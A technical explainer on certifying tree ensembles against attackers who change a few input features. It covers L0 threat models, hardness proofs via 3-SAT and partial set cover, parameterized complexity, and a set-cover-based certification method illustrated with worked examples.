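# Certifying tree ensembles against sparse feature changes: hardness, partial set cover and the cases that can be solved

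## Tree ensembles, sparse attacks and certificates

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees into one prediction. Random forests and boosted trees are the best-known kinds. They are a standard choice for tabular data (data in rows and columns), such as loan applications, blood tests or records of network traffic. Someone who benefits from a wrong prediction, such as a spammer or a fraudulent loan applicant, can often change a few entries of a record before it reaches the model. Certifying a prediction means proving that no such change can alter it.

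Ordinary forests can be very fragile when an attacker changes only a few features. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2021), in *Feature partitioning for robust tree ensembles and their certification in adversarial scenarios*, trained a random forest of 300 trees on a wine data set with 13 features. The forest classified every test input correctly, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% against an attacker who could change any two features of each input, and to zero against one who could change any three. The test set was small, about 36 wines, but the drop in accuracy is clear enough.

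### Trees, paths and votes

Each internal node of a decision tree tests whether one feature of the input is at most a fixed threshold, x_f ≤ v. If the test is true, the input moves to the node's left child, otherwise to the right child, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the tree's output. A tree with a single test and two leaves is a stump.

A small tree for loan applications might first test whether income is at most 30,000. If not, the input goes right, to a leaf with the output +1 (grant). If so, it goes left, to a second node that tests whether the applicant has missed at most one payment. This node has a leaf +1 on the left for yes and a leaf −1 (refuse) on the right for no. An applicant aged 41 with an income of 25,000 and three missed payments goes left, then right, and ends at −1.

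The nodes that an input passes on its way down the tree form its prediction path. Only the tests on this path affect the output, and most fast certification methods for sparse attacks start from this fact. For example, no node on the path tests the applicant's age, so this tree would still output −1 if the age took any other value.

An ensemble combines its trees by majority vote or by adding scores. In majority voting, every tree outputs +1 or −1, and the class with more votes wins. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) assumes an odd number of trees, which rules out ties. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) describes additive scoring for both boosted trees and random forests. Each leaf holds a real number, the ensemble adds up the numbers from all trees, and the prediction is +1 if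 the sum exceeds a threshold, usually zero. If three trees give 0.8, −0.3 and −0.1, the sum is 0.4, so the ensemble predicts +1 even though two of the three scores are negative. An attacker can simply count trees under majority voting, because they all weigh the same, but under additive scoring must account for the fact that one tree can outweigh several others.

### An attacker who changes a few features

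Write an input with d features as x = (x₁, …, x_d). A sparse attacker with budget b may replace x by any input x′ from the set

A_b(x) = { x′ : ‖x − x′‖₀ ≤ b }.

The L0 norm of the change, ‖x − x′‖₀, is the number of coordinates in which x and x′ differ. Each change can be any size. With b = 1, the applicant above may claim no missed payments or an income of ten million, and either false claim changes the small tree's output from −1 to +1. The applicant may not claim both an income of 25,100 and two missed payments, because those are two changes, even though both are small.

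The attacker knows the whole model and may choose different features to change for each input. The attack comes after training, so the model stays fixed. Tampering with the training data is a separate threat. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) gives a physical example that fits this definition well. In a network where a different sensor measures each feature, an attacker who takes over one sensor controls that feature completely but has no control over the others.

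Counting changes suits tabular data because it needs no common unit, whereas any measure based on the size of changes has to weigh a year of age against a euro of income. *CaFA* (2025), a method for attacking neural networks on tabular data, rescales the columns because their value ranges differ and changes of equal size can take very different effort. It also treats the number of altered features as a separate measure of the attacker's effort. Even after rescaling, a changed record that is numerically close to the original may not make sense, as the review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) points out. The L0 count does not prevent this either, since a sparse attacker may enter an age of −500. A proof that covers every value also covers the sensible ones, but some inputs may fail certification only because of records that could never occur.

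Much of the research on robustness instead assumes an L∞ attack, in which the attacker may change every feature, but each only slightly. A proof of robustness to such attacks does not cover a large change to one feature, nor does a proof covering changes of any size to b features extend to small changes to b + 1 features.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate for an ensemble T, an input x and a budget b is a proof that T(x′) = T(x) for every x′ in A_b(x). Sometimes the proof is very short. Suppose three trees vote on the applicant and all three output −1. The applicant's path tests income and missed payments in the first tree, only age in the second, and only years in the current job in the third. Changing one feature can affect at most one of these paths, so at least two votes for −1 remain. This argument is a certificate for b = 1 and requires no search through possible incomes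 or ages.

The same argument fails for b = 2, since two changes can affect two paths. The method therefore cannot certify the input, but the input may still be safe. For example, every leaf of the second tree that the applicant can reach by changing age may also hold −1.

Soundness and completeness determine what one can conclude from a certification method. A method is sound if it never certifies an input that an attacker within the budget can flip, and complete if it certifies every input that no such attacker can flip. Either property is easy to have alone, since a method that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. Soundness is indispensable, because without it a certificate proves nothing. Completeness is a matter of degree in practice, and people often give up some of it for speed. When a sound but incomplete method does not certify an input, either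 the input is open to attack or the method is too loose to show that it is safe. Li, Xie and Li (2020) distinguish these two cases in *SoK*, a survey of certification for neural networks. The input remains undecided until something else shows which case holds.

Some certificates hold only with high probability. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that the leading L0 defences before theirs classified many randomly masked copies of an input, which gave a guarantee with a small chance of error. The three-tree argument and the other certificates based on counting trees have no such chance of error.

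A certificate also does not show that the prediction is correct. A model that rejects every applicant has a certificate for every input and every budget, but it is useless. Any measure of quality must therefore take correctness into account as well.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A successful attack on the model proves that a harmful change exists, since anyone can run the changed input x′ through the ensemble and compare the outputs. But *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) stresses that an attack's failure to find a harmful change does not imply that none exists. The attack may have missed it, since with 30 features and a budget of 3 there are 4,060 ways to choose the features alone, before choosing any values.

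*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) presents a new sparse attack on neural networks that classify images, and shows photographs on which it succeeds where two earlier attacks fail. The failure of the earlier attacks therefore did not show that the networks were safe on those photographs. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the new attack was 1.8 to 13.9 percentage points stronger than Sparse-RS, one of the two earlier attacks.

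Three measures of accuracy follow from this. Let a test set contain n inputs, of which the model misclassifies w without any attack, and let a be the number of correctly classified inputs that an attacker within the budget can flip. Accuracy under attack is

1 − (w + a)/n,

the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does. Certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and for which the method in use finds a certificate. A sound method never certifies any of the a inputs, so this share cannot exceed accuracy under attack. Accuracy against a particular attack counts as lost only those inputs that this attack manages to flip, and there are at most a of them. Hence

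certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ accuracy against any particular attack.

All the quantities on the left are available for one forest. In the 2021 paper with the wine results, Calzavara and colleagues also trained about 300 trees on a breast cancer data set, using a method meant to withstand three changed features. Accuracy was 0.939 without attack, and an exhaustive search found that it fell to 0.781 under attack with a budget of 3. Two incomplete methods certified 0.763 and 0.737. With a fifth of the 569 records in the test set, the forest classified 107 records correctly, and 89 of those predictions survive every attack within the budget. One incomplete method certified 87 of the 89, and the other, which was faster, certified 84.

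Exact figures of this kind often can't be computed, and the result should then be reported as an interval. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, gives one for network intrusion detectors against an attacker who can shift 42 features by limited amounts. Zaro first ran a set of attacks and noted that the worst result among them was not a certified bound. Using an exact solver, Zaro then proved that at the largest shift the random forest detected between 98.8% and 99.3% of the malicious connections. Part of the width of such an interval comes from inputs that the solver could not settle, of which there were 49 across all runs and models.

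### Three covering problems

The fast methods for certifying forests rest on a family of problems about choosing sets. Take five elements, 1 to 5, and four sets:

A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {3, 4}, C = {5}, D = {2, 4}.

Set cover is the problem of covering all the elements with as few sets as possible. Here that takes three sets. We need A because only A contains 1, and C because only C contains 5. Neither contains 4, so we also need B or D.

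Maximum coverage instead fixes the number of sets and seeks to cover as many elements as possible. Two sets can cover at most four elements, for instance with A and B. The sizes of A and B add up to five because both contain the element 3, so adding up sizes can overstate how many elements the chosen sets cover.

Partial set cover, in the form that Chekuri, Quanrud and Zhang (2019) study in *On Approximating Partial Set Cover and Generalizations*, is the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain at least a given number of elements. In the example, covering four elements takes two sets. If the given number is the total number of elements, the problem is ordinary set cover.

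Certification uses a yes-or-no version: are there at most b sets that together contain at least δ elements? With b = 2, the answer is yes for δ = 4 and no for δ = 5. Solving maximum coverage also gives the answer, which is yes exactly when the best choice of b sets covers at least δ elements. In a forest, the sets will correspond to features and the elements to trees.

### Easy and hard problems

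With four sets one can try every combination, but with hundreds there are too many to try. Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time.

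Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) illustrates the gap between checking a solution and finding one with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check a list of 300 names by looking up all 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying all the groups. Partial set cover is similar. Anyone can check a proposed choice of sets by counting the elements it covers, but finding a good choice may take very long.

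A reduction from one problem to another is a fast translation that turns every case of the first into a case of the second with the same answer. A fast algorithm for the second problem therefore yields one for the first. So if the first is hard, the second is too, and the usual way to prove a new problem hard is to reduce a known hard problem to it. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Finding large groups of mutual friends is NP-complete, and so are the yes-or-no versions of the covering problems. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for all of NP, so P would equal NP. Most theorists doubt that P equals NP, but the question was still open in December 2026. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular inputs can be easy.

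Deciding whether a sparse attack exists is in NP, because a successful changed input x′ proves that one does, and running x′ through the ensemble takes time at most proportional to the size of the model. For tree ensembles in general, the problem is NP-complete. Certifying is harder than attacking because it requires ruling out every successful x′ rather than finding one.

Someone certifying a forest first checks whether the model allows exact certification in reasonable time. If it doesn't, they set up a partial set cover problem for each correctly classified input and try the bound that is fastest to compute, then a tighter one, and then use exact search on any inputs still undecided. If too many remain undecided after that, it may be better to train a different forest. Before anyone relies on the result, the certifier has to check that the attacker assumed in the proof matches the one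 the system will face.

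## Why exact certification is hard

Kantchelian and colleagues proved in 2016 that attacking a tree ensemble is NP-complete in general. Later papers cite this proof to explain why exact certification is hard, but it assumes that the attacker may change every feature. Proving hardness for an attacker who may change only a limited number of features requires a second argument, which starts from partial set cover.

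### From a formula to an ensemble

The 2016 proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables makes a given formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause joins three literals by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. An example with two clauses is

(p ∨ q ∨ ¬r) ∧ (¬p ∨ q ∨ r),

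where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

A clause fails only when all three of its literals are false, so the first clause above fails only if p and q are false and r is true. Kantchelian and colleagues build one tree for each clause. The input has one feature per variable, and a value above 0.5 stands for "true". Each tree tests the three variables of its clause in turn. The one path that makes the clause false ends in a leaf with value −m, where m is the number of clauses, and every other leaf has value 1. The ensemble uses additive scoring with a threshold of zero.

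In the example, m is 2. If p and q are false and r is true, the first tree gives −2 and the second gives 1, so the sum is −1. If p is true and the other two are false, the first tree gives 1 and the second gives −2, so the sum is again −1. Each of the other six assignments satisfies both clauses, so the sum is 2.

The same happens with any number of clauses. An assignment that satisfies the formula scores m. Any other assignment makes at least one clause false, and the tree for that clause contributes −m. The other trees add at most m − 1, so the total is negative. Some input therefore gets a positive score exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The translation takes time proportional to the length of the formula, so deciding whether an ensemble ever predicts +1 is NP-complete. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) reuses the idea with two trees per clause to show that it is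 also NP-complete to decide whether an ensemble's output has a certain kind of abrupt oscillation.

Exact certification is hard because the trees have to be examined together, as an unsatisfiable formula shows. The formula contains all eight three-literal clauses over p, q and r, one for each pattern of negations. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so seven trees output 1, one outputs −8, and the sum is always −1. The ensemble therefore never predicts +1, although each tree on its own outputs 1 on seven of the eight assignments.

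The problem in this proof has no starting input and no budget. Kantchelian and colleagues conclude that finding the nearest misclassified input is hard under any distance measure, because it requires finding a misclassified input. A sparse attacker faces the problem in the proof when its budget b equals the number of features. In their paper on feature partitioning, Calzavara and colleagues cite the proof for NP-completeness against L0 attackers, which is correct as long as the budget may be that large. The proof does not show whether the problem is still hard when the budget is too small for the attacker to change most of the input.

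### Attacking is in NP, certifying is in coNP

The certifier asks whether the prediction is safe. A successful changed input x′ is evidence that the answer is "no", and it also places the attacker's question in NP. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "no" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Certifying is coNP-complete, meaning that it belongs to coNP and every problem in coNP reduces to it.

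An attacker can prove that an attack exists by showing a single input. To show that the eight-clause ensemble never predicts +1, one can list all eight assignments, but with 100 variables such a list has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, and nobody knows a shorter form of proof that works for every ensemble. If NP and coNP are different, as most theorists believe, then for some safe inputs every certificate is too long to check in polynomial time.

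The distinction makes no difference to running time, since a program that answers one question in polynomial time also answers the other. This may be why the literature is often loose about it. Wang and colleagues, for instance, call verification itself NP-complete. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*. They report that, for ensembles of decision trees, it is NP-complete to decide whether changing at most a given number of features can alter the prediction, and coNP-complete to decide whether holding a given set of features at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take.

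The second question arises when the certifier already knows which features the attacker controls. It is hard even without a search for the best features to attack, because many free features can take too many combinations of values to list. A certificate for budget b requires a guarantee for every choice of b free features. When b is small, the combinations of values for each choice are few enough to list, and most of the computation comes from the number of choices.

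### From partial set cover to a limited attack

The feature-partitioning paper translates the attack on a forest into maximum coverage, which is useful for certifying. Proving hardness requires going the other way, by building a forest from an arbitrary covering problem.

The construction below is derived from the definitions. The closest published result is by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022). *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* studies an attacker who tampers with training data. In their ensembles, several submodels may train on the same block of data, and they assume that any change to a block can corrupt every submodel trained on it. Finding the fewest blocks that corrupt enough submodels is then partial set cover, so they conclude that computing the exact guarantee is NP-hard. Decision trees under sparse attacks don't require this assumption,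 because one can build trees that become wrong whenever the attacker changes one of their features.

We can build a tree ensemble from any partial set cover problem with m elements, a budget b and a target δ between 1 and m. Each set becomes a feature, and the input x is zero everywhere, with +1 as the correct class. Each element gets a chain tree that tests x_f ≤ 0.5 for every feature f whose set contains the element. If all these tests are true, the tree votes +1. At the first false test, the input exits to a leaf that votes −1.

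All m trees vote correctly on x. If the attacker switches a feature on by raising it above 0.5, every tree whose element lies in the corresponding set votes incorrectly. The exact value doesn't matter, because the trees only test whether a feature is above 0.5. The number of wrong trees therefore equals the number of elements that the chosen sets cover.

The forest's vote must still change exactly when δ trees have turned wrong. We ensure this by adding constant trees, each a single leaf. If 2δ − 1 − m is zero or positive, we add that many trees that always vote +1. The forest then has 2δ − 1 trees, so δ wrong votes are the smallest possible majority. If 2δ − 1 − m is negative, we add m − 2δ + 1 trees that always vote −1. The forest then has 2m − 2δ + 1 trees, and once the attacker has turned u of the original m trees, u + m − 2δ + 1 votes are wrong. This is a majority exactly when u is at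 least δ.

The example from the previous section shows the construction at work, with the sets A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {3, 4}, C = {5} and D = {2, 4}. Tree 1 tests only A, tree 2 tests A and D, tree 3 tests A and B, tree 4 tests B and D, and tree 5 tests only C. For δ = 4 we add two trees that are always correct, and for δ = 5 we add four. With b = 2, the attacker has six pairs of features to choose from:

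| Features switched on | Trees turned wrong | Correct and wrong votes, δ = 4 | Correct and wrong votes, δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 to 4 | 5 to 4 |
| A, C | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3 to 4 | 5 to 4 |
| A, D | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 to 4 | 5 to 4 |
| B, C | 3, 4, 5 | 4 to 3 | 6 to 3 |
| B, D | 2, 3, 4 | 4 to 3 | 6 to 3 |
| C, D | 2, 4, 5 | 4 to 3 | 6 to 3 |

Three of the pairs flip the forest of seven trees and none flips the forest of nine, which matches the answers to the covering problem. For δ = 2, the second kind of padding adds two trees that are always wrong, so the vote starts at 5 to 2. Switching on C makes it 4 to 3, while switching on A changes three trees' votes and makes it 2 to 5.

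The forest never has more than 2m − 1 trees, and the number of tests equals the sum of the set sizes, so the translation takes polynomial time. Finding an attack within a budget is therefore NP-complete for majority voting, and certifying that none exists is coNP-complete. Both results also hold for additive scoring, since a majority vote is a sum of scores of +1 and −1.

The construction also rules out good approximations. When δ = m, the smallest successful attack has the same size as the smallest set cover. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), which uses set cover to prove a hardness result for neural networks, quotes a known theorem on approximating it. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln m of the smallest cover, where o(1) shrinks to zero as m grows. The same limit applies to estimating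 the smallest number of features an attacker needs. Methods that work well on trained forests must therefore rely on a property that the constructed forests lack.

### How small the trees can be

A tree in this construction has one test for each set that contains its element. If every element lies in exactly two sets, all the non-constant trees have two tests and three leaves. We can then draw the sets as points and the elements as lines between them, and the attacker's problem becomes partial vertex cover, in which the attacker must choose at most b points that together touch at least δ lines. Touching all the lines is the ordinary vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete, so finding sparse attacks is hard even with trees of depth 2. *Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (2017) uses vertex cover in a similar way for a different problem, finding the input with the highest total score. Its ensemble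 has one tree per point, which lowers the score if that point is chosen, and one tree per line, which lowers the score if neither end is chosen.

If every element lies in only one set, the trees are stumps and the problem is easy, because the attacker takes the b largest sets. The general problem is hard because a single tree can depend on several features, which makes the sets overlap.

Some papers wrongly claim that sparse attacks make verification hard even for simpler models than this. The 2023 paper on verifiable learning by Calzavara and colleagues states that verification is NP-complete for every Lp norm even when the ensemble consists of stumps. The proof by Wang and colleagues covers only p strictly between zero and infinity, and their paper gives a fast exact algorithm for stumps under L0 attacks.

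*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) states a similar theorem for "large-spread" ensembles, in which an attacker can use each feature against at most one tree. Its proof starts from the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of integers add up to a given total. In the L0 case, an integer s becomes a tree with a chain of s tests on s separate features, so the attacker must change s features to gain s points. The number 10³⁰ takes only 31 digits to write, but its tree would need 10³⁰ tests. The paper argues that most leaves need not be built, but the chain alone is too long for the translation to run in polynomial time.

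The paper's own algorithm for these ensembles also contradicts the theorem in the L0 case. Its running time is proportional to the budget and to the size of the ensemble. The paper calls this pseudo-polynomial because the budget can be very large, but an L0 budget counts changed features, so an attacker can never use more than the total number of features. The algorithm therefore takes polynomial time in the L0 case, and the problem cannot be NP-hard unless P equals NP. The theorem's proof for the L1 norm, which puts the integers into thresholds instead of chains, does not have this flaw.

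### When only some quantities are small

NP-completeness applies when the number of features, the number of trees and the budget can all grow. In practice the budget is often two or three. Parameterized complexity handles such cases by treating one quantity as a parameter k and analyzing how running time grows with the input size n while k stays small.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·n^c, where the exponent c does not depend on k. The factor f(k) may grow very fast, but it only multiplies n^c. A problem belongs to the larger class XP if some algorithm solves it in time n^f(k), which is polynomial for each fixed k but has an exponent that grows with k. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, 2^k·n is about a million steps, whereas n^k is 10³⁰.

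Researchers argue that a problem in XP is not FPT by showing that it is W[1]-hard. This means it is at least as hard, in terms of the parameter, as finding k people among n who are all friends with each other. Nobody has found an FPT algorithm for finding such a group, and most experts believe none exists.

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) applies this framework to explanations. A local contrastive explanation is a set of features that can change the model's prediction on a given input when only those features are changed. The features are binary, so changing one means flipping it. The smallest contrastive explanation is therefore the smallest successful sparse attack, and the paper's results for majority-vote forests apply directly to sparse attacks.

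Finding the smallest attack on a single tree takes polynomial time. For a forest, the problem is in XP with the budget b as the parameter, because one can flip each set of at most b features and run the forest on the result, which takes on the order of n^b runs for n features. Each set needs only one run, since a smallest attack flips every feature in its set.

Ordyniak and colleagues also show that the problem is W[1]-hard in the budget, even if no tree has more than five nodes (two tests and three leaves). Their proof turns the friends problem into a forest. It assumes that the n people fall into k groups with no friendships inside a group. The friends problem is still hard under this assumption, and no set of mutual friends can have more than k members. Each person becomes a feature, and all features are zero in the starting input. For every pair of people who are not friends, the forest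 contains n copies of a tree that votes for the new class unless both their features are switched on. For every person, one tree votes for the new class if that person's feature is switched on. The remaining trees always vote for the old class.

In an example with four people and k = 3, everyone is friends except b with d and c with d, so the groups are {a}, {b} and {c, d}. The ensemble has 21 trees, with eight for the two missing friendships, four for the people and nine that are constant. At the start, eight trees vote for the new class. Switching on a, b and c adds three votes, which gives 11 of 21, a majority. Switching on a, b and d also adds three votes but loses the four votes from the trees for the missing friendship between b and d, which leaves seven. Switching on only two friends gives ten votes, so the attacker can win only by finding three mutual friends.

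Making the trees smaller therefore does not, in general, remove the budget from the exponent of the running time. The vertex cover construction also shows this. If every vertex in a graph has r edges, then b vertices touch b·r edges exactly when no edge joins two of them. Setting δ = b·r therefore turns the attack into a search for b vertices with no edges between them. This search is also W[1]-hard, even though every tree has only two tests.

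A second parameter is the number of trees. Ordyniak and colleagues merge the forest into a single tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf receives the majority vote of the original leaves on its path. For T trees with at most ℓ leaves each, the merged tree has at most ℓ^T leaves, so the problem is in XP. It is also W[1]-hard in the number of trees, even when the parameter includes the budget. The hardness proof allows large trees, so a few of them can encode a complicated graph.

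*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) gives a similar bound for exact verification against attacks that change every feature slightly. With K trees, n leaves per tree and d features, the time is the smaller of O(n^K) and O((2Kn)^d), where O(·) leaves out constant factors. Bassan and colleagues state that their results extend from binary to real-valued inputs. They advise that a few deep trees are computationally preferable to many shallow ones. This advice makes sense for ensembles of a handful of trees, but random forests usually have hundreds.

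The problem is FPT when the parameter combines the number of trees and their size. In the simplest argument, T trees with at most s tests each use at most T·s features, so it is enough to try every setting of those features, of which there are at most 2^(T·s). Ordyniak and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which the size of a tree counts only the leaves of whichever class has fewer. They translate the forest into a logical circuit and apply a general algorithm whose running time depends on a measure of the circuit's complexity. They bound this measure by 3·2^L, where L is the total number of leaves counted.

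### Two changed features and 300 trees

The results that use the number of trees as a parameter are of no practical help for a forest of 300 trees. If each tree has eight leaves, the bound on the merged tree is 8³⁰⁰ leaves, a number with 271 digits. Many of these leaves would be unreachable because their paths contradict one another, but the theorem does not guarantee that few remain. The FPT result is also impractical, since 3·2^L exceeds 10⁹⁰ once each tree contributes a single leaf to L.

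The budget is much more useful. With 1,000 binary features and b = 2, the attacker can change one feature in 1,000 ways or two features in 499,500 ways. Running all the changed inputs through 300 trees takes about 150 million tree evaluations per original input, which a computer can do in seconds.

With real-valued features, the attacker also chooses a new value for each changed feature, but only the position of that value relative to the thresholds matters. Suppose that the 300 eight-leaf trees contain 2,100 tests in total, spread evenly over 30 features with no threshold repeated. Each feature then has 70 thresholds, which divide its range into 71 intervals, so the attacker can move it to 70 others. For b = 2 this gives about 2.1 million changed inputs and 640 million tree evaluations, which is feasible for one input but slow for a test set of thousands. For b = 5 there are about 240 trillion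 changed inputs. W[1]-hardness makes it unlikely that any algorithm avoids this kind of growth on every forest.

Trained forests need not be worst cases, and Kantchelian and colleagues note that the ensembles that common training methods produce may be easy to attack in practice. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* reports experiments in which a general-purpose solver had ten seconds per input to check ordinary boosted ensembles of up to 500 trees against budgets of one, two and three features. The solver settled every input on images of T-shirts and dresses, but it left about 42% undecided on images of the handwritten digits 2 and 6, and ran out of time on more than 90% in a web spam data set.

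Some of these failures are not due to the hardness of the problem, because they occurred on inputs with a budget of one, for which the attacker has at most one relevant change per threshold. An ensemble of 500 trees with 256 leaves each has at most 127,500 thresholds, so trying every change would have settled those inputs with at most about 64 million tree evaluations. In a separate speed test, the solver took exactly as long for a budget of three as for a budget of one, which suggests that it was searching for the smallest attack of any size instead of using the budget to limit its search.

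## Turning a forest into a partial set cover problem

A certifier can build a covering problem from a trained forest and one input, the reverse of the hardness proof, which built a forest from a covering problem. Calzavara and colleagues described this construction in a 2020 technical report and revised it for their 2021 journal paper on feature partitioning. It ignores the exact thresholds and records only which features could affect which trees, and in which direction each would have to change. This leaves far fewer cases to check. In the previous section's forest of 300 trees and 30 features, an attacker with a budget of 5 could choose from about 240 trillion changed inputs, but only about 4.6 million combinations of five features and their directions. However, the method fails to certify some safe inputs.

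### Building the sets

The basic version applies to majority voting with two classes, and to inputs that the forest classifies correctly. Let |T| be the number of trees. The certifier runs the input x through every tree and notes its path and its vote. The trees that vote for the correct class form the set C, and the other |T| − |C| trees are already wrong. The deficit is half the number of trees, rounded up, minus the trees that are already wrong:

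δ = ⌈|T|/2⌉ − (|T| − |C|).

If 80 of 101 trees are correct, for example, 51 wrong votes are needed and 21 exist already, so δ = 30.

The rounding matters when the number of trees is even. In the 2021 paper, a tie counts as −1, so half the votes are enough to overturn a correct prediction of +1 but not one of −1. The formula uses half as the threshold for both classes, which is sound, though for class −1 the threshold can be one vote too low. A program that required more than half would wrongly certify some inputs of class +1. This could affect the paper's experiments, where several forests have 300 trees.

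For each feature f, the certifier then collects the correct trees whose path for x tests f. It ignores tests that are not on that path. A tree with eight leaves at equal depth contains seven tests, but only three lie on any one path.

The last step splits each of these sets by direction. If the test x_f ≤ v is true, the attacker must raise x_f above v to divert the input. If it is false, the attacker must lower x_f to v or below. This gives two sets per feature:

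S_f⁺ = { t in C : the path of x in t contains a true test on f },

S_f⁻ = { t in C : the path of x in t contains a false test on f }.

In the loan tree from the first section, the applicant with an income of 25,000 and three missed payments passes the test "income at most 30,000" and fails the test "at most one missed payment". If refusing the loan is correct, this tree belongs to S⁺ for income and to S⁻ for missed payments. Claiming a lower income or more missed payments cannot change the tree's output.

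A changed value cannot be both higher and lower than the original, so the attacker may use S_f⁺ or S_f⁻ but not both. We call a choice of at most b sets a cover if it uses no feature in both directions and the sets together contain at least δ trees. The certifier checks whether a cover exists. If none does, x has a certificate.

An idealised forest shows how much the path and direction rules help. Suppose that 300 trees are all correct, so δ = 150, and that each has eight leaves at equal depth. The tests are spread evenly over 30 features, and no tree tests a feature twice. If each set held every tree that tests its feature anywhere, it would hold 70 trees, and three features could form a cover. Sets based on paths hold 30 trees, so a cover needs at least five features. If half the tests on the paths are true, each direction set holds 15 trees, and a cover needs at least ten features. Trained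 forests use some features much more than others, so their largest sets, which matter most to the attacker, are bigger than these averages.

### An example with nine trees

In the following example, every feature of x is 0, every test in the forest has the form x_f ≤ 0.5, and the correct class is +1. The features are called A, B and D to I because C already stands for the correct trees.

| Tree | Tests on the path of x | Votes −1 when |
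|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A is raised |
| 2 | A, then B | B is raised and A is not |
| 3 | A, then B | A or B is raised |
| 4 to 9 | one each of D, E, F, G, H, I | its own feature is raised |

"Raised" means raised above 0.5. Trees 2 and 3 differ only in the leaf that an input reaches when A is raised, which votes +1 in tree 2 and −1 in tree 3.

All nine trees are correct on x, so δ = 5. The input passes every test, so all the S⁻ sets are empty. The others are

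S_A⁺ = {1, 2, 3}, S_B⁺ = {2, 3}, S_D⁺ = {4}, S_E⁺ = {5}, and so on up to S_I⁺ = {9}.

With a budget of 2, the attacker can cover at most four trees, by choosing A together with one of the features D to I. A and B together cover only three, because both trees in S_B⁺ are also in S_A⁺. No pair covers five, so x has a certificate for b = 2.

### Every attack gives a cover

The certificate is valid because, by a proposition in the 2021 paper, a cover exists whenever some x′ in A_b(x) makes the forest predict the wrong class.

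To prove this, take such an x′. At least ⌈|T|/2⌉ trees are wrong on x′. At most |T| − |C| of these were already wrong on x, so at least δ trees are correct on x and wrong on x′. For every feature f that differs between x and x′, choose S_f⁺ if its value is higher in x′ and S_f⁻ if it is lower. This selects at most b sets, and never both S_f⁺ and S_f⁻ for the same feature.

We now show that the chosen sets contain all the newly wrong trees. In each such tree, x and x′ end at different leaves, so their paths first split at some node. Let its test be x_f ≤ v. If x passes the test and x′ fails it, then x_f ≤ v < x′_f. The value has risen, so we chose S_f⁺, and the tree belongs to that set because x's path contains a true test on f. If x fails and x′ passes, then x′_f ≤ v < x_f. The value has fallen, so we chose S_f⁻, which contains the tree by the same reasoning. The chosen sets therefore contain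 at least δ trees and form a cover.

The proof works for each input separately, so every attackable input in a test set has a cover. Inputs without a cover therefore cannot be attacked, and the certifier needs to run an exact search only on the rest. Calzavara and colleagues understate this result. They say that the inputs with a cover are at least as numerous as the attackable ones, but that one cannot claim the first group contains the second, although their own proposition proves it does. They also mistakenly say in one sentence that exact search is reserved for inputs without a cover, while their algorithm correctly runs it on inputs with one.

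### Some covers give no attack

With a budget of 3 in the nine-tree example, the features A, D and E cover trees 1 to 5, which is enough for a cover. But if the attacker raises these three features, tree 2 still votes +1, because the input now takes its other branch and reaches a leaf of the correct class. Four trees are wrong and five are correct, so the prediction holds. No other choice of three features does better:

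| Budget | Most trees that the sets can cover | Most trees that an attack can turn wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |

The smallest cover uses three features and the smallest successful attack uses four. At b = 3 the input is safe, but the method cannot certify it.

The difference comes from Calzavara and colleagues' simplifying assumptions that a tree that is wrong on x stays wrong after the attack, and that a correct tree becomes wrong as soon as the attacker changes a feature on its path. Both assumptions favour the attacker, so they can leave a robust prediction uncertified but cannot produce a false certificate. The proof above does not require either assumption to be true.

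A feature change that makes one tree wrong can also make a wrong tree right. Suppose a forest has three trees. Tree 1 tests A, tree 2 tests D, and tree 3 is wrong on x but votes correctly if A or D is raised. One more wrong vote would change the outcome, so δ = 1. Raising A alone makes tree 1 wrong, which would be enough if tree 3 stayed wrong. But it also makes tree 3 right, so the vote is still 2 to 1 for the correct class.

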